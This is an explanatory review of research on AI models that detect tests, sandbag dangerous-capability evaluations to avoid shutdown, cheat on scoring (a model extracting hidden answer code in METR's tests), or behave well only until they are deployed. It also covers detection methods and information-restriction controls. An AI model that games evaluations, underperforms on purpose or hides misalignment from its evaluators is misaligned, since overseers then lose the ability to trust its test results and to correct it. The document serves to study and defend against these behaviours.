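Developers may use test results to argue that a model is safe enough to deploy. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such an argument depends on its assumptions about the model. In the paper's example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and deploys it for 10,000 real tasks if it writes no insecure code in any test. Before testing, the chance that the assistant is misaligned is 50 per cent. The table combines the paper's results with direct calculations from its set-up.

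| Assumption about a misaligned assistant | Chance that a passing assistant is misaligned | Insecure programs if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves on 1% of tasks, whatever the circumstances | Below 0.005% | 100 |
| Always recognises tests | 50% | 10,000 |
| Cannot tell tests from real use | 27% | 10 |
| Recognises 1% of real tasks but no tests | 50% | 100 |

A misaligned assistant that adapts to the tests, but cannot tell them from real use, misbehaves about once in 1,000 tasks. At that rate, it passes 37 per cent of the time and writes about ten insecure programs. The company might naively assume that the assistant does not adapt, and conclude that one that passes is almost certainly aligned.

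The last row is the most worrying because testing fails even though the assistant never recognises a test. The assistant behaves well until it sees a clear sign of real use, so it passes any number of tests. In this example, that is its best strategy even if it recognises only one real task in 1,000.

Chen and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for their own game, in which misaligned models dislike behaving well. A selector who can commit to a strategy in advance and run enough tests can screen out nearly all misaligned models, even if the models get clues about whether they are being tested. The result requires every clue that appears in real use to have at least some minimum chance of appearing in each test. Selectors should therefore look for features found only in real use and reproduce them in some of the tests.

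Kovařík and colleagues also consider harm that the evaluator cannot detect, such as a subtle security flaw that looks like an honest mistake. By their formula, if the assistant values a subtle flaw even a thousandth as much as an obvious one, it never risks an obvious one, so it passes every test and puts subtle flaws in all its work. More tests would not help, but a better way of checking code would.

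### Hiding dangerous abilities

Tests for dangerous abilities reverse the usual incentive, because a model passes by scoring low. A model can deliberately underperform, or sandbag, even when it knows it is being tested. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* by Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) considers a misaligned model that knows both this and the rules of the test. The model gives 50 answers, each scored from 0 (safe) to 90 (extremely dangerous), and is rewarded for danger. If its running total reaches a threshold, the developer shuts it down or retrains it, and it loses what it has gained. If the total stays below the threshold, the model can act as it likes for another T′ steps.

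The value of a strategy to the model is therefore

expected reward during the test + chance of survival × T′ × 78.4

where 78.4 is the average reward from its most dangerous action. In simulations with a lenient threshold of 1,000, the model takes that action for the first five to ten answers and then mixes in safer ones. With a threshold of 200, it soon switches mostly to the safest action, which averages only 2.4.

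Dyer and colleagues propose a likelihood-ratio test to distinguish a sandbagging model from an incapable one, since both would score low. The test compares how probable the observed scores would be if the model were following the best sandbagging strategy with how probable they would be if the safest action were all it could manage.

In simulations with a threshold of 500, this test was almost perfect, even when the model stood to gain a very long period of freedom. It did worse with thresholds of 200 and 100, and could become almost useless at 100, because a strict threshold forces a sandbagging model to act just like an incapable one. But a threshold of 100 would be impractical, because a truly incapable model would reach it about 55 per cent of the time, by direct calculation from the scores that Dyer and colleagues assume.

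Detection depends on the threshold the model expects, so Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping it unaware of how strict the test is and how much freedom would follow. The statistical test requires only the scores, which suits an outside evaluator. But it is designed to detect one particular strategy, and Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced model might anticipate the test and sandbag in a less recognisable way. A real evaluator would also have to consider models that are honestly mediocre, not just incapable.

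An evaluator with access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also add a little random noise to them. Work by Tice and colleagues in 2024, cited by Dyer and colleagues, found that this could improve the scores of models that had been instructed or trained to sandbag, whereas one would normally expect noise to make a model worse.

### How well models recognise tests

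Researchers usually measure test recognition by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen case of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use across 13 benchmarks and found an AUROC above 0.75. It cites an earlier study of 1,000 transcripts, in which nine leading models reached up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps.

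A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to *EvalDetectBench*, models that do not reason in writing before answering mention it less than 1 per cent of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore examined the internal activity of six open-weight models. In every model, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on that activity) separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. These models therefore contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but a probe alone can't show that they use it.

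The simple version of the game gives an idea of how much recognition at this level could matter. Suppose the model gets a hint each time it is tested or used, the hints follow bell curves of equal width in the two cases, and the model misbehaves only when a hint points strongly enough to real use. The table shows the chance of harmful deployment for a misaligned model that chooses the optimal cutoff.

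| AUROC | Four tests | Nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8% | 4% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 16% |
| 0.83 | 35% | 24% |
| 0.95 | 61% | 51% |

If a model recognises tests with an AUROC of 0.83, nine tests protect the selector about as well as one test that the model cannot recognise. These figures may be too pessimistic for current models, because the studies asked the models directly whether they were looking at a test, and a model working on a task may not check. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites research suggesting that larger models recognise tests better, so the problem is unlikely to fade.

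A model can also undermine a test by exploiting its scoring. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
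|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* explains that METR has too few long tasks, with only five of the 228 meant to take 16 hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier scored at least 16 hours. Someone choosing between the two models would therefore rank GPT-5.6 Sol lower if cheating counts as failure and far higher if it counts as success. Counting it as failure makes sense for a buyer who wants honest work, but it may understate what the model could do if someone misused it.

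METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation, but found the openness of the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. If OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating and concealment, it would probably catch more serious misalignment too. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. That concern is reasonable, but it makes the selector's choice harder, since a truly better model would also misbehave less. METR concludes that telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing does not provide.

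### Whether current models are strategic enough

These games assume that every copy of a model pursues the same aim and calculates the best way to achieve it. Current models are much less consistent. In one example that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.7 noticed that a high score on biology questions would prevent its deployment and planned to give some wrong answers. It then decided that the questions were probably a test of its ethics and answered correctly. The evaluators could read this reasoning.

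This is a good reason not to treat the calculated probabilities as forecasts, but a weaker objection to using them as limits, because the limits apply to confused and clever models alike. With four tests that look exactly like real use, the chance of harmful deployment is at most 8.2 per cent, whatever the value of d. A model that misbehaves half the time does harm only 3.1 per cent of the time, because it usually fails a test first, and one that misbehaves 1 per cent of the time does harm 1 per cent of the time. If a model's lapses are not independent, the limit is 20 per cent, because a single lapse is equally likely to fall on any of the five occasions.

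The limits fail if a model behaves differently in tests and real use, but this can happen even if the model isn't strategic. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode because people had programmed them to. Kovařík and colleagues also describe an experiment with digital organisms, in which researchers tried to prevent fast replication by checking the replication rate at certain times. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly only during the checks. A developer who keeps discarding models that fail a test could similarly select for models that behave differently when tested.

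Some researchers expect developers to solve the problem by making tests indistinguishable from real use, or by detecting deception inside the model. Others expect sufficiently advanced models to recognise any test, in which case work on better tests creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues think there is too little evidence to tell which view is right. More capable AI will help developers build realistic tests, but it will also be better at spotting them, and nobody knows which effect will be larger.

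### Relying on a model without knowing its aims

A selector who cannot tell whether a model is aligned can still limit the damage by controlling what the model knows and how much it decides. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies an AI that decides which patients receive a treatment. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and treating nobody is worth 0. The AI's objective is either the same as the designer's or the opposite.

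The designer can fix the share of patients who receive the treatment, which is easy to check afterwards, and limit how much the AI's information reveals about who will benefit. The designer chooses both to maximise a weighted average of the best-case and worst-case payoffs.

In one example, the treatment helps four patients in nine, and the designer puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. If the AI can identify exactly who will benefit and treats four patients in nine, the payoff is 4/9 at best and −4/9 at worst. The weighted average is −1/9, so treating nobody would be better. Treating fewer patients doesn't solve this, because with unlimited information every unit of gain in the best case comes with a loss of at least one unit in the worst.

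Limiting the information does help. Suppose the AI can still identify patients who are certain to benefit, but cannot identify any group in which fewer than a third would benefit. The designer lets it treat one patient in six. An aligned AI treats only patients who benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. The worst a misaligned AI can do is treat a group in which a third benefit, for a payoff of −1/18. The weighted average is now 1/36, and Fudenberg and Liang show that the designer cannot do better.

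The best restriction is therefore one-sided. When a treatment is unlikely to help, the designer should let the AI learn freely who clearly needs it, but limit what it can learn about who would be harmed. When a treatment usually helps, the designer should instead let the AI learn freely who should not get it, but limit what it can learn about who is sure to benefit.

The designer can also rely on the AI for only some groups of patients. This works best in groups where the treatment helps about half the patients, because making the same decision for everyone does little good there. Fudenberg and Liang give an example with three age groups. The last column of the table is calculated directly from their model.

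| Age group | Share of patients helped | Rely on the AI if the weight on the worst case is below |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 70% | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 0.56 |

Treating nobody over 75 is already right nine times out of ten, so even a fairly optimistic designer should ignore the AI for that group, whereas only a very cautious designer should ignore it for the youngest group.

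Restricting the information an AI can see avoids the problem of test recognition, because it limits the harm even if the AI behaves perfectly until deployment. But the designer has to know how much the permitted information reveals, which is realistic for a short list of medical measurements and much less realistic for free text. A capable AI may also infer a withheld fact from others it can see. The approach is therefore easiest to apply to narrow, repeated decisions and hardest to apply to a general assistant that can search the web and gather its own information.
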